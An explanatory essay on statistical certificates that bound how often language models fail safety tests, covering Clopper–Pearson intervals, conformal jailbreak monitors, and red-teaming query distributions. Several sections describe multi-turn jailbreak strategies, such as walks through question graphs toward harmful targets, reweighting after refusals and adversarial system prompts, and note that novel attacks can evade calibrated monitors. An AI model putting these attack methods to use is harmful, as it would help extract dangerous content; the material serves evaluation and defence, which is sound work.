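# How far certified risk bounds hold for unseen adversaries and new query distributions

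## What a risk certificate says

A statistical risk certificate bounds how often an AI system fails. A tester computes the bound from a random sample of queries, at a chosen confidence level. Factory inspectors have long used the same arithmetic to bound the share of defective parts, and clinical researchers have used it to bound the rate of a side effect. Its application to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, is recent. A benchmark, which is a fixed list of test prompts, measures performance only on those prompts, and a proof covering every possible input is infeasible for models of this size. A certificate covers a whole population of queries, nearly all of which nobody will ever run, but it bounds only how often failures occur in that population.

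### The quantity under test

Three choices settle what a certificate is about. The system is the model together with its settings and any filters around it. The query distribution, written $D$, is a recipe that picks test queries at random, some with higher probability than others. The judge, written $J$, is the person or model that marks each response as a failure (1) or not (0). Together they determine the failure probability

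$$p = \Pr_{q \sim D}\left[J(\text{response to } q) = 1\right],$$

the chance that a query drawn from $D$ gets a response that the judge marks as a failure. It is a fixed number, and nobody knows it.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, treat a whole conversation, rather than a single prompt, as one query. For each of 68 harmful targets, such as instructions for making a toxin, they assembled 100 related but milder questions and used a random process to combine them into conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each conversation, which counted as a failure if any response revealed the target. With 100 questions, there are up to $100^5$, or ten billion, possible five-question conversations, too many to run them all.

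The randomness can also come only from the model's sampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) fixes a single prompt and lets the model pick each word, or piece of a word, at random. In the paper's example, the model gave no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 (a setting that controls how freely it departs from its likeliest words) and four at temperature 1.0, so $p$ can change even when the model and prompt stay the same. The judge matters as much, because a stricter one that flags borderline answers raises $p$ without any change in the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) concludes that a harm rate is not a property of a model, since it also depends on the procedure that elicits the harm and the rule that scores it.

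### Independent and exchangeable draws

The tester draws a calibration sample of $n$ queries from $D$, runs them and counts the failures, $X$. Turning this count into a bound on $p$ requires an assumption about the draws, usually that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every query comes from the same $D$ and no draw affects another. Each run then fails with probability $p$, and because the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$.

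Some methods need only a weaker assumption than i.i.d. sampling, which is that the items are exchangeable. Random items are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. I.i.d. items are always exchangeable, as Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) note in *Conf-Guard*, but exchangeable items need not be independent. For example, prompts that a tester draws at random from a finite pool without replacement are exchangeable, but they are not independent because each draw changes what is left in the pool.

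Both conditions apply to whole queries. If a query is a conversation, its turns may depend on one another to any degree, and an attacker may change strategy after every refusal, as long as the conversations themselves are i.i.d. or exchangeable. Real test sets can fail to meet even this requirement, in ways that depend on how they were collected.

### From a count to an interval

For i.i.d. pass/fail runs the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. It collects every value of $p$ that the count does not rule out. Take a candidate value, say 10%, and ask how often a system with that failure rate would produce as few failures as the tester saw. If the answer is "almost never", 10% is too high. The upper limit $p_U$ is the value at which this chance has fallen to exactly $\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is one minus the confidence level (0.05 for 95% confidence). The lower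 limit $p_L$ comes from the mirror-image test, which asks how often the system would produce as many failures as that:

$$\Pr(\text{at most } X \text{ failures} \mid p_U) = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \Pr(\text{at least } X \text{ failures} \mid p_L) = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper equation reduces to $(1-p_U)^n = \alpha/2$, which gives $p_U = 1 - (\alpha/2)^{1/n}$. For 50 runs without a failure at 95% confidence, the upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/50}$, or 7.1%, so the result is consistent with a system that fails about one time in fourteen.

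A tester who cares only about the upper limit can assign all of $\alpha$ to it. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives this one-sided version, in which $\alpha$ replaces $\alpha/2$. To put $p$ below 0.1% with 95% one-sided confidence, the tester needs $0.999^n \le 0.05$, which takes 2,995 runs without a failure. (The two-sided interval would take 3,688.) At 95% one-sided confidence, $n$ runs without a failure bound $p$ at about $3/n$, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million such runs.

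Kaur applies the same arithmetic to safety benchmarks. If a model's harm rate is 1%, the chance that 299 prompts all produce no harm is below 5%. The public benchmark AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough if its prompts are roughly independent trials. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Observing no harm in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate by about 14. For 0.05% over 0.1%, the factor is 1.3, which is almost no evidence.

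A few failures widen the interval quickly. With 50 runs and 95% two-sided confidence:

| Failures in 50 | Observed rate | Interval for $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.3% to 16.5% |

Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations for each combination of target and distribution, and every median interval they report for Amazon's Nova Premier matches one of the four rows. All four rows contain 5%, so with a sample of this size, a model with no observed failures and one with three could both have a true failure rate of 5%. Wide intervals matter less when the failure rate is high. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime targets, under one of the distributions, the median interval ran from 72.1% to 93.5%. That interval is 21 points wide, but even its lower end means the model fails on most of those conversations.

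The 95% describes the procedure rather than any single interval, which either contains $p$ or does not. If testers repeated the test many times with new samples, at least 95% of their intervals would contain $p$. This matters when there are many certificates. With 68 targets, four distributions and six models, Wang and colleagues had 1,632 intervals to compute. At 95% confidence, we should expect up to about 80 of them to miss their true values, and we can't tell which.

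The Clopper–Pearson interval is also preferable to the textbook one, which takes the observed rate plus or minus a margin from the bell curve, because its coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95%. After zero failures, the textbook interval shrinks to the single value $p = 0$. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed how often the nominal 95% textbook interval contains the true rate when $p$ is 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time at 591 runs, but only 79.2% at 592. The extra misses understate the risk, because at 592 runs a tester who sees a single failure gets an upper limit just below the true rate. Brown and colleagues nonetheless call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative", because its real coverage is often well above the stated level, and they recommend shorter intervals unless the user insists on the guarantee. A certificate requires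 that guarantee, and therefore a somewhat larger sample.

If a method only counts harmful outputs, its lower limit is zero when a run finds none, but this does not show that $p$ is zero. Nazeri and colleagues avoid this problem for a single prompt by steering a search towards harmful outputs and adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to the ones found. The sum cannot exceed $p$, so it is a lower bound that needs no confidence level.

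### High-probability bounds and conformal guarantees

The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is a high-probability bound on $p$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the draw of the calibration sample, the limit is at or above $p$, and in that case the bound remains valid for every later query from $D$. A full statement of the guarantee includes both the bound and the confidence level.

For a conformal guarantee, an operator usually names a target rate, then uses past examples to set a threshold that meets it. Conf-Guard is a monitor of this kind for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. It scores a conversation after every turn and halts it once the score falls to the threshold. To set the threshold, the operator collects malicious conversations labeled to show where the first unsafe response occurs.

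Suppose there are 99 calibration conversations and the target is to stop 90% of attacks in time. Each conversation has a lowest threshold that would have stopped it before the unsafe response reached the user. The operator sorts these 99 values and sets the threshold to the 90th from the bottom. If a new attack arrives and all 100 conversations are exchangeable, the new one's value is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the order, and in 90 of those places the threshold stops it. The argument does not depend on any property of the model or the scores. A monitor that halts every conversation immediately would also meet the target, so Zhang and colleagues report how many harmless conversations theirs interrupts. A small sample can also force the monitor to halt every conversation. With 15 calibration conversations and a 95% target, the rule requires 15.2 successes out of 15,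 so the threshold goes to its strictest possible setting.

The 90% in the example is an average over random draws of both the calibration sample and the next attack, which is how *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines the guarantee. An operator, however, has one calibration sample and uses its threshold for thousands of conversations. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the average does not by itself keep the success rate near the target for that one sample. Under the standard conformal method, the success rate varies across calibration samples according to a Beta distribution. In the example, the mean is 90%, but 46% of calibration samples would produce a monitor that stops fewer than 90% of attacks, and about 6% would produce one that stops fewer than 85%.

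The gap narrows as the sample grows. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits Vovk with proving in 2012 that, under the standard method, a calibration sample is very unlikely to produce an error rate far above the target. An operator can therefore turn a conformal guarantee into a high-probability bound by allowing a margin above the target. The high-probability bound is more useful for a system that will run for a long time on one calibration.

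A certificate's label does not show which kind of guarantee it gives, so the reliable check is what the stated probability ranges over. For example, *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) bounds the risk of language models that look up documents before answering. It calls the result a "conformal generation risk", and the bound is a high-probability one, at confidence $1-\delta$ over the calibration sample.

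### Single queries, worst queries and other distributions

Whichever form a guarantee takes, it concerns an average over $D$. A failure probability of 5% could mean that every query fails one time in twenty, or that 95% of queries never fail and the other 5% always do. The number of failures in the sample has the same distribution in both cases. If the 5% that always fail are the queries in one language, the system never works safely for speakers of that language. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) notes that the overall guarantee of conformal methods also allows large differences between subpopulations. A guarantee for each particular input would be much stronger, but according to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), when the system predicts a number, no method can provide one with prediction sets of finite size unless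 it makes further assumptions.

The certificate provides even less information about the worst query. Wang and colleagues assume that any language model will fail on some conversation if the space of conversations is large enough, so they measure how often failures occur. If ten billion conversations are equally likely, an upper limit of 7.1% allows for about 700 million that make the model fail. The certificate doesn't show which conversations these are or how hard they would be to find.

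A bound under $D$ also does not carry over to another distribution, because $p$ itself changes. In the cybercrime results for Claude Sonnet 4, the median interval was 2.8% to 20.5% when the process picked questions without regard to how they related to one another and sometimes added a jailbreak prompt. It was 19.5% to 46.7% when the process picked linked questions that ended close to the harmful target. The model, the judge and the list of targets were the same. Each interval is valid for its own distribution, but using the lower one to estimate the risk from linked questions would badly understate that risk.

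### The meaning of "distribution-free"

Papers on these methods often call their guarantees "distribution-free", meaning that $D$ may have any shape and the tester need not be able to write it down. The term does not mean that the guarantees hold for whatever queries arrive later. Many older statistical methods work only if the data follow a particular curve, such as the bell curve. Clopper–Pearson is also distribution-free, because the judge reduces each run to pass or fail, and the number of failures in $n$ i.i.d. runs follows the binomial distribution exactly, whatever the shape of $D$.

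A distribution-free guarantee still requires the calibration sample and the later queries to come from the same distribution $D$. The bound holds for any such $D$, but calibrating on $D$ does not guarantee the bound on a different distribution $D'$. In the conformal argument, the new conversation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places only if it comes from the same source as the other 99. An attack of a new kind may land in the top ten places every time. Kang and colleagues describe the shared distribution as an assumption of existing conformal risk analysis. Zhang and colleagues, whose guarantee is distribution-free, name the constant invention of new jailbreak techniques as one of its two main limitations.

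## The query distribution is part of the claim

Certification methods work for any query distribution, so the tester chooses $D$. That choice can change the result as much as the choice of model does, and a failure rate is meaningful only if $D$ is specified. Engineers who measured the reliability of ordinary software met this problem in the 1980s.

### The operational profile

A program has too many possible inputs to test them all, and its users supply some more often than others. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) call a list of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies an "operational profile". A tester who draws test cases in those proportions can say, with a stated confidence, how likely the program is to run for 1,000 hours without failing. That statement applies only to what Musa and Ackerman call a "probabilistically defined environment", which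 the profile defines.

Musa (1999) illustrates the idea with a telephone system. Voice calls that someone answers make up 18% of its operations, unanswered voice calls 17% and faxes 15%, and the list continues until it covers everything the system does. If operation $i$ has frequency $w_i$ and fails with probability $f_i$, the overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_i w_i f_i.$$

Suppose the software fails on 2% of faxes and never on anything else. Under this profile its failure rate is 0.15 × 2%, or 0.3%. In an office that sends only faxes, the same software fails 2% of the time. So $p$ depends on both the software, which determines the $f_i$, and its users, who determine the $w_i$.

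To save time, testers sometimes change how often each kind of run occurs by not repeating runs that are unlikely to reveal anything new. This makes failures more common in testing than in use. In Musa and Ackerman's example project, the correction factor is two, so they expect half as many failures per hour in operation as in testing. For software from an outside supplier, Musa and Ackerman have the buyer and supplier agree on a profile first and then draw the acceptance tests from it.

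Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, were less hopeful about converting results from one profile to another. They wrote that a program's reliability means its reliability "in a particular environment". The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A mechanical engineer can test a part under more load than it will ever carry and then trust it under normal load. Software usually has no such scale of stress because its failures come from particular combinations of events, so a program that passes a harsh test may still fail a gentler one that exercises different combinations.

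*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective by the same two authors, found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so other doubts had become more important, such as whether testers could trust the rule that decides what counts as a failure. Language-model testers are in a similar position. Running more queries is easy and narrows the interval, but the interval still describes the same $D$ and the same judge.

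### Recipes for prompts

A telephone company can estimate a profile from records of its existing systems. Nobody has such records for attacks on an unreleased model, so testers write a procedure for generating queries and certify the model against the distribution it produces.

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) bounds how often a model treats demographic groups alike. In its framework, LLMCert-B, one query is a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. The paper turns a fixed set into a distribution by adding a random prefix to its prompts. The prefix may be a string of random tokens (the word pieces that a model reads), a mixture of known jailbreaks, or a jailbreak whose numerical representation in the model is randomly perturbed.

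The three prefix distributions differ in the access an attacker needs. Anyone can type random tokens or recombine published jailbreaks. Perturbing a prompt's internal representation requires access to the model's internals, so a certificate for that distribution applies to attackers who can download the model. Users of a closed chatbot cannot generate those queries.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) built distributions for three tasks: leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each query pairs an ordinary request with an adversarial system prompt (instructions the model reads before the user's message). They started the system prompts from short paragraphs that make the request sound legitimate, then randomly inserted lines of pressure, such as an order not to refuse, after each sentence. $D$ gives every pair the same probability, and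 they drew 300 prompts per task.

For each prompt, the tool explores the model's possible replies in order of probability and adds up the probabilities of those that break the rule. It marks the prompt as risky once it has proved that the total is above 10%. The "distributional risk" is the share of $D$ that the tool marks as risky. With 95% confidence, this share is at least 42% on the privacy task for each of the five models tested. On toxicity, the lower limits range from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

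These figures cover narrower populations than the task names suggest. Wadhwa and colleagues built the 4,096 pairs in the insecure-code distribution from 32 of the 486 C and C++ tasks in a public benchmark. The other 454 tasks have probability zero, so a model could do much better or worse on them without changing the certificate. All 10,000 privacy pairs are variations on a single persona. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that anyone adopting a model recompute its rate under the distribution of queries they will serve.

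Outsiders struggle to check a query distribution that exists only as a researcher's script, so *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small programming language for defining one. A Lumos program samples part of a graph, whose nodes might be questions or objects in a street scene, and turns the sample into a text or image prompt. The prompts are i.i.d. by design. One program produces road scenes with a right turn in the rain, for which Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as input, gave unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90%. Because the program defines $D$ exactly, critics can see what they are disputing. Developers can also edit the program when a new threat appears, but the edited version defines a new distribution, so the tester has to sample again.

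### Four walks through a question graph

C3LLM, the conversation-testing framework that Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has the most detailed recipes. For each harmful target, they had three language models name people or books connected with the subject and write five questions about each. For a target about explosives, the models might name Alfred Nobel. They kept 20 of these people and books per target, for a total of 100 questions.

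The questions form a graph. An edge joins two questions if a standard measure of similarity in meaning puts them between 0.4 and 0.8, so that neighbors are related without being near-copies. A conversation consists of five different questions, and Wang and colleagues choose them in four ways:

- Random node: the tester picks each question uniformly from those not yet used and ignores the edges. Every question has a 20% chance of getting a jailbreak prompt in front of it, so about two-thirds of conversations contain at least one.
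- Graph path: the tester picks the last question first, uniformly from all 100, and then walks backwards along the edges, so that each question leads to a related one.
- Graph path with a harmful ending: the walk is the same, but the last question must come from those most similar to the harmful target.
- Adaptive with rejection: the first question is random, and each later one depends on whether the model refused the question before it. After an answer, neighbors at least as close to the target get a weight of 2.5 and the others a weight of 1. After a refusal, the weights swap.

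Suppose an attacker following the adaptive rule asks a question with four neighbors closer to the target and six farther away. If the model answers, the chance that the next question is closer is $4 \times 2.5 / (4 \times 2.5 + 6)$, or 62.5%. If it refuses, the chance drops to $4 / (4 + 6 \times 2.5)$, or 21%. The attacker is therefore more likely to move toward the target after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

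The table gives the median 95% intervals over the 40 cybercrime targets for three of the six models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Random node | Graph path | Harmful ending | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

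For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the random-node interval corresponds to 9 failures in 50 conversations, an observed rate of 18%, and the adaptive interval to 23 in 50, or 46%. The two intervals do not overlap, although the model, targets and judge were the same. Neither percentage is the model's real failure rate, and because the intervals are medians, individual targets may show a larger gap or none.

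The distributions' order of severity also depends on the model. The one with jailbreaks is the mildest for gpt-oss-120b but the harshest for DeepSeek-R1, while Llama does worst on paths with a harmful ending. Littlewood and Strigini described this lack of a scale of stress. Including jailbreaks would therefore make a test conservative for DeepSeek-R1 but not for gpt-oss-120b.

Comparisons between models also depend on $D$. With random nodes, DeepSeek-R1's observed rate is about 85%, nearly five times that of gpt-oss-120b. Under the adaptive rule, it is about 69%, one and a half times gpt-oss-120b's rate. Both tests rank the two models in the same order, but a buyer deciding whether the safer model is worth a higher price would see a much larger advantage with random nodes.

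Some details of a recipe matter much less. When Wang and colleagues varied the size of the question set from 50 to 150 on a single target, or changed the similarity thresholds, the bounds changed little. Longer conversations raised the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 but barely affected those for gpt-oss-120b. More frequent jailbreaks generally raised the bounds for the weaker models and left those for Claude and gpt-oss-120b almost unchanged. A tester can learn which details matter for a given model only by varying them.

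Measured risk depends heavily on whether the queries are single questions or whole conversations. Wang and colleagues also sent each of the 100 questions on its own and recorded the share that produced a harmful answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower limit for conversations exceeded this share by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 combinations of target and distribution. Part of the difference is that a five-question conversation gives the model five chances to fail. But models also sometimes refused a question in isolation and answered it when other questions surrounded it, even unrelated ones.

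### Probabilities and shares

Wang and colleagues interpret an interval of 40% to 60% to mean that at least 40% of all possible sequences can trigger a catastrophic response. This is correct only when $D$ gives every sequence the same probability. Their graph paths are not equally likely, even though each step of the walk is chosen uniformly.

A model's failure probability can be far from the share of possible conversations on which it fails. Suppose that each conversation has two questions and that the last one must be either A, which has 2 neighbors, or B, which has 50, so there are 52 possible conversations. The tester picks A or B with equal probability, then picks one of its neighbors uniformly at random as the first question. Each conversation ending in A therefore has probability 1/4, and each one ending in B has probability 1/100. If the model fails only on the two conversations ending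 in A, its failure probability is 50%, but it fails on about 4% of the possible conversations. If it fails only on the conversations ending in B, its failure probability is still 50%, but it fails on about 96% of the possible conversations.

BEAVER's distributions make every pair equally likely, so its probability bounds can be read as shares of the prompts. The lowest privacy limit is 42.6%, for Gemma-3-12B, which means that at least 4,260 of the 10,000 prompts are risky for that model. C3LLM uses unequal probabilities, partly to give more weight to conversations that an attacker might plausibly hold. Its bounds therefore describe how often a randomly drawn conversation fails, not how many of the possible conversations are dangerous.

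### Reacting to replies and redesigning the attack

The adaptive rule raises a further difficulty because the questions depend on the model under test. In Wang and colleagues' samples, gpt-oss-120b refused roughly 20% of queries and Claude Sonnet 4 about 15%. The walk's path depends on which questions a model refuses, so two models that refuse different questions do not receive the same set. The results fairly compare how the models fare against the same attacker, but not how they fare on the same questions.

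An attacker's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible next question, given the conversation so far. Running $\pi$ against a model $M$ produces a distribution over whole conversations, $D_{\pi,M}$, and the certificate bounds the failure rate under that distribution. The conversations are i.i.d. as long as $\pi$ and $M$ stay fixed and every conversation starts afresh. If the developer updates the model, its replies change, and so do the questions that $\pi$ generates from them, so the tester needs a new sample.

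Wang and colleagues allow a policy to include a second language model that rewrites the questions in light of the conversation, provided that the tester treats that model as part of the attack and that it produces a well-defined distribution. The bound covers even attacker responses that nobody wrote down in advance, because the tester sampled conversations in which the attacker was free to make them.

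The bound does not cover a change of policy. In one variant, Wang and colleagues altered the adaptive rule so that each refusal led to a question with a randomly mutated jailbreak in front of it. This required new conversations and new intervals. For one target, the intervals were 14.6% to 40.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 75.7% to 95.5% for Mistral Large. They give no interval for the original rule on that target, so the figures do not show whether the change helped the attacker. In another experiment, they replaced the weight of 2.5 with values from 1.5 to 3.5, and the bounds changed only moderately. These extra tests are reassuring about small changes to this policy, but the original certificate gave no reason to expect that result.

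An attacker can be "adaptive" in two senses, and only the second threatens a certificate. In the first, a person rephrases a question after every refusal, always by the same method. This is a fixed policy, and a tester can include it in $D$. In the second, a person studies a week of refusals and returns with a different method, so the policy itself changes in response to the particular system.

### Lower bounds carry further than upper bounds

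An attacker is free to choose among distributions. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all query distributions that a given attacker could produce, and let $p^*$ be the highest failure rate available in that set. If the certified distribution $D$ belongs to $\mathcal{A}$, and the certificate puts $p_D$ between a lower limit $p_L$ and an upper limit $p_U$, then

$$p_L \le p_D \le p^*.$$

The attacker can always use $D$, so the lower limit on $p_D$, the risk under $D$, is also a lower limit on $p^*$, the attacker's best result. The upper limit $p_U$ applies only to $p_D$, and $p^*$ may be far higher because the attacker can choose something other than $D$.

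For gpt-oss-120b, testing only random nodes would have given a median upper limit of 31.4%. If an attacker had then switched to the adaptive rule, the median lower limit would have been 31.8%, which is above that upper limit. The adaptive lower limit remains valid whatever other attacks people discover later, because attackers can still use the adaptive rule.

The floor holds only if the attacker can sample $D$ and faces the same system that the tester did. An attacker using a closed model cannot sample LLMCert-B's internal perturbations, but most attackers can sample C3LLM's distributions. That takes only a list of questions, a publicly available similarity model and, for the adaptive rule, seeing whether the model refused. If the live product has an extra filter, or suspends accounts after several refusals, the floor may no longer hold.

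The lower limit $p_L$ does not apply directly to ordinary traffic. If a fraction $w$ of all conversations come from $D$ and nothing is known about the rest, the overall failure rate is at least $w \times p_L$. If one conversation in a thousand comes from the adaptive rule and the lower limit is 31.8%, the guaranteed minimum overall rate is only about 0.03%. A high lower limit is therefore strong evidence about what an attacker can do, but much weaker evidence about how often the average user will see a failure.

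Separately, BEAVER's intervals are lopsided because they count every undecided prompt as not risky. On insecure code, the tool marked 103 of the 300 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 54 as safe, and left 143 undecided. The resulting interval is 29.0% to 40.0%. Its lower end is a valid lower limit on the true share of risky prompts, but its upper end is not a valid upper limit. If all the undecided prompts were risky, the count in this sample would be 246 out of 300.

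Certificates of high risk thus generalize better than certificates of low risk. For chemical and biological targets, the median interval for Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.1% to 10.6% under all four of C3LLM's distributions. This is good evidence that these four low-effort ways of asking rarely work on that model, but it does not limit how often a different way could succeed.

### Four kinds of deployed query

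After release, queries can relate to $D$ in four ways, and the certificate's value is different for each.

The certificate was built for queries that are fresh draws from $D$, and for these the bound holds as stated. This might be the case when a company certifies an internal tool on a random sample of its own requests and the distribution of requests does not change.

Other queries come from $D$ with its probabilities altered, as when an office starts sending more faxes. In C3LLM, for example, the tester produces paths with a harmful ending by keeping only the ordinary graph paths whose last question is close to the target. If 20 of the 100 questions qualify, each remaining path becomes about five times as likely, and the probability of every other path drops to zero. That multiple is the density ratio, a query's probability under the deployed distribution divided by its probability under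 the certified one. For gpt-oss-120b, restricting the paths in this way moved the median interval from 22.9–50.8% to 30.9–59.7%. The original sample still carries some information about the reweighted conversations because it could have included any of them, and how much depends on the size of the density ratio.

By contrast, a tester who certified only paths with a harmful ending would never have drawn a conversation that ends on any of the other 80 questions. Those conversations lie outside the support of $D$, the set of queries to which $D$ gives non-zero probability. The same is true of the 454 coding tasks that BEAVER's distribution leaves out, a jailbreak invented next year, and, for a certificate based on English questions, the same questions in Welsh. The sample contains no such queries, so without a further assumption about how the system behaves on them, its failure rate there could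 be anything from 0 to 100%.

The last kind consists of queries optimized against the system by trying many and keeping those that work. They may lie inside or outside the support. Without its jailbreaks, C3LLM's random-node rule can produce about nine billion different conversations, all equally likely. Suppose a model fails on one in a thousand of them. An attacker who finds one failing conversation and keeps sending it will succeed almost every time, if the model replies consistently. The density ratio for that conversation is about nine billion. No tester can write this distribution down in advance, because it depends on where the system fails and changes whenever the developer fixes a failure. An operator may not recognize it either, since an attacker's conversation can be identical to one that $D$ produced by chance.

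## Conditions on how the queries are drawn

A bound can be wrong because of how the tester ran the test, even when every deployed query is a fresh draw from $D$. The tester may have counted near-copies of one prompt as separate draws, or changed the system after the test. The judge may have mislabeled responses. The tester may also have used the same calibration sample to choose the system and to compute its bound, which is harder to notice.

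### Prompts from a common template

Suppose a tester writes 20 jailbreak templates, puts 50 different harmful requests into each and runs the resulting 1,000 prompts. A model that recognizes a template will probably refuse most of its 50 prompts, so the later ones add little information. The intra-cluster correlation $\rho$ measures this. It is the share of the total variation in results that lies between clusters (here, templates) rather than within them. With $m$ prompts per cluster, the design effect and the effective sample size are

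$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}.$$

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The design effect multiplies the variance of an estimate, so the interval widens by its square root. With 50 prompts per template and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 5.9. The 1,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 169 independent ones, and the interval is 2.4 times as wide. To narrow it much further, the tester needs more templates, because adding prompts to the same 20 can never raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above $20/\rho$, or 200.

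Kaur illustrates the effect of correlation with $\rho = 0.1$ and clusters of ten, which gives a design effect of 1.9. If AdvBench were clustered to that degree, its 520 prompts would be equivalent to 274 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a 1% harm rate. Correlations in real data can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when language models name individuals in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 observations were equivalent to 407 independent observations.

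The effective sample size is a guide for planning, and Kaur warns against putting it into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent runs. A model that includes the correlation can be used instead, such as the beta-binomial, in which each cluster has its own failure rate. The choice matters a great deal when a test finds no failures. With 1,000 independent prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit is then 0.3%. If the prompts come from 20 templates, each of which either always works or never does, the tester has in effect run 20 trials, and the limit is 13.9%. Twenty clusters are also too few for the usual correction to standard errors. *GYROval* (2026) cites a finding by Cameron and Miller that this correction understates the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 clusters.

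Whether the prompts count as clustered depends on what the tester wants to claim. If $D$ consists of only these 20 templates, and the tester picks a template and a request afresh for every prompt, the 1,000 draws are i.i.d. and the 0.3% limit is correct, but it does not apply to a 21st template. To make a claim about jailbreak templates in general, the tester has to treat the 20 templates as the sample.

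Repeated responses to one prompt raise the same problem. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Counting by prompt gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the harmful rate. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response matters most to users, because responses are what they receive. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found none that reported how strongly results were correlated.

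### A frozen system

A certificate applies to one particular system. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify judge models, which label another model's responses as safe or unsafe, by bounding how often the labels are wrong. The bound holds as long as the responding model's weights, decoding procedure and system prompt, and the distribution of prompts, stay the same between certification and deployment.

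All four concern the model that the judge monitors, because a judge's error rate can change even when the judge doesn't. Suppose a judge mislabels 40% of long responses and 5% of short ones. If 10% of responses are long, its overall error rate is 8.5%. If the operator then adds "be thorough" to the system prompt and 60% of responses become long, the error rate rises to 26%.

The condition allows the responding system to combine several models, and it allows hostile prompts. Egida, one of the four datasets that Lamb and colleagues use, consists entirely of jailbreak attempts.

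Testers can't easily check that a hosted model stays the same throughout a test, because the provider may update it without notice. If an update halfway through raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%, the measured rate will be about 3%, which is wrong for both versions.

### Errors by the judge

So far $p$ has meant the rate at which the judge marks failures. If the tester wants the rate of real failures, the judge's mistakes matter. Let $t$ be the share of real failures that the judge flags (its true-positive rate) and $f$ the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake (its false-positive rate). Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the judged rate $p_J$ to the true rate $p$:

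$$p_J = f + (t - f)\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{p_J - f}{t - f}.$$

If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses will flag 2.8% of all responses, and most of those will be harmless. If the true failure rate is 20%, the same judge will flag 17.6%. It therefore overstates the risk of a model that rarely fails and understates the risk of one that often does.

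For a certificate of safety, missed failures are more serious than false alarms. If a judge never raises a false alarm but catches only half of all failures, 1,000 runs with no flagged failures bound the judged failure rate at 0.3% and the true rate at 0.6%.

In practice nobody knows $t$ and $f$, so Feng and colleagues estimate them from a small set of human-labeled responses and widen the safety margin to allow for the uncertainty. Suppose a tester has 10,000 responses scored by the judge just described and wants to show that $p$ is below 5%. If $t$ and $f$ were known exactly, the judged rate would have to be below 5.5%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 4.5%. If the estimates come from 200 human labels, 20 of them failures, the judged rate has to be below 4.1%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 2.7%. More judged responses would hardly change this, because nearly all of the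 extra margin comes from having only 200 labels.

The theorem in *Noisy but Valid* is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee stated in the abstract. It limits the chance of a false certificate to the chosen level plus a remainder that shrinks as the sample sizes grow. The method uses a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues say may lose precision when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety testing. They suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases.

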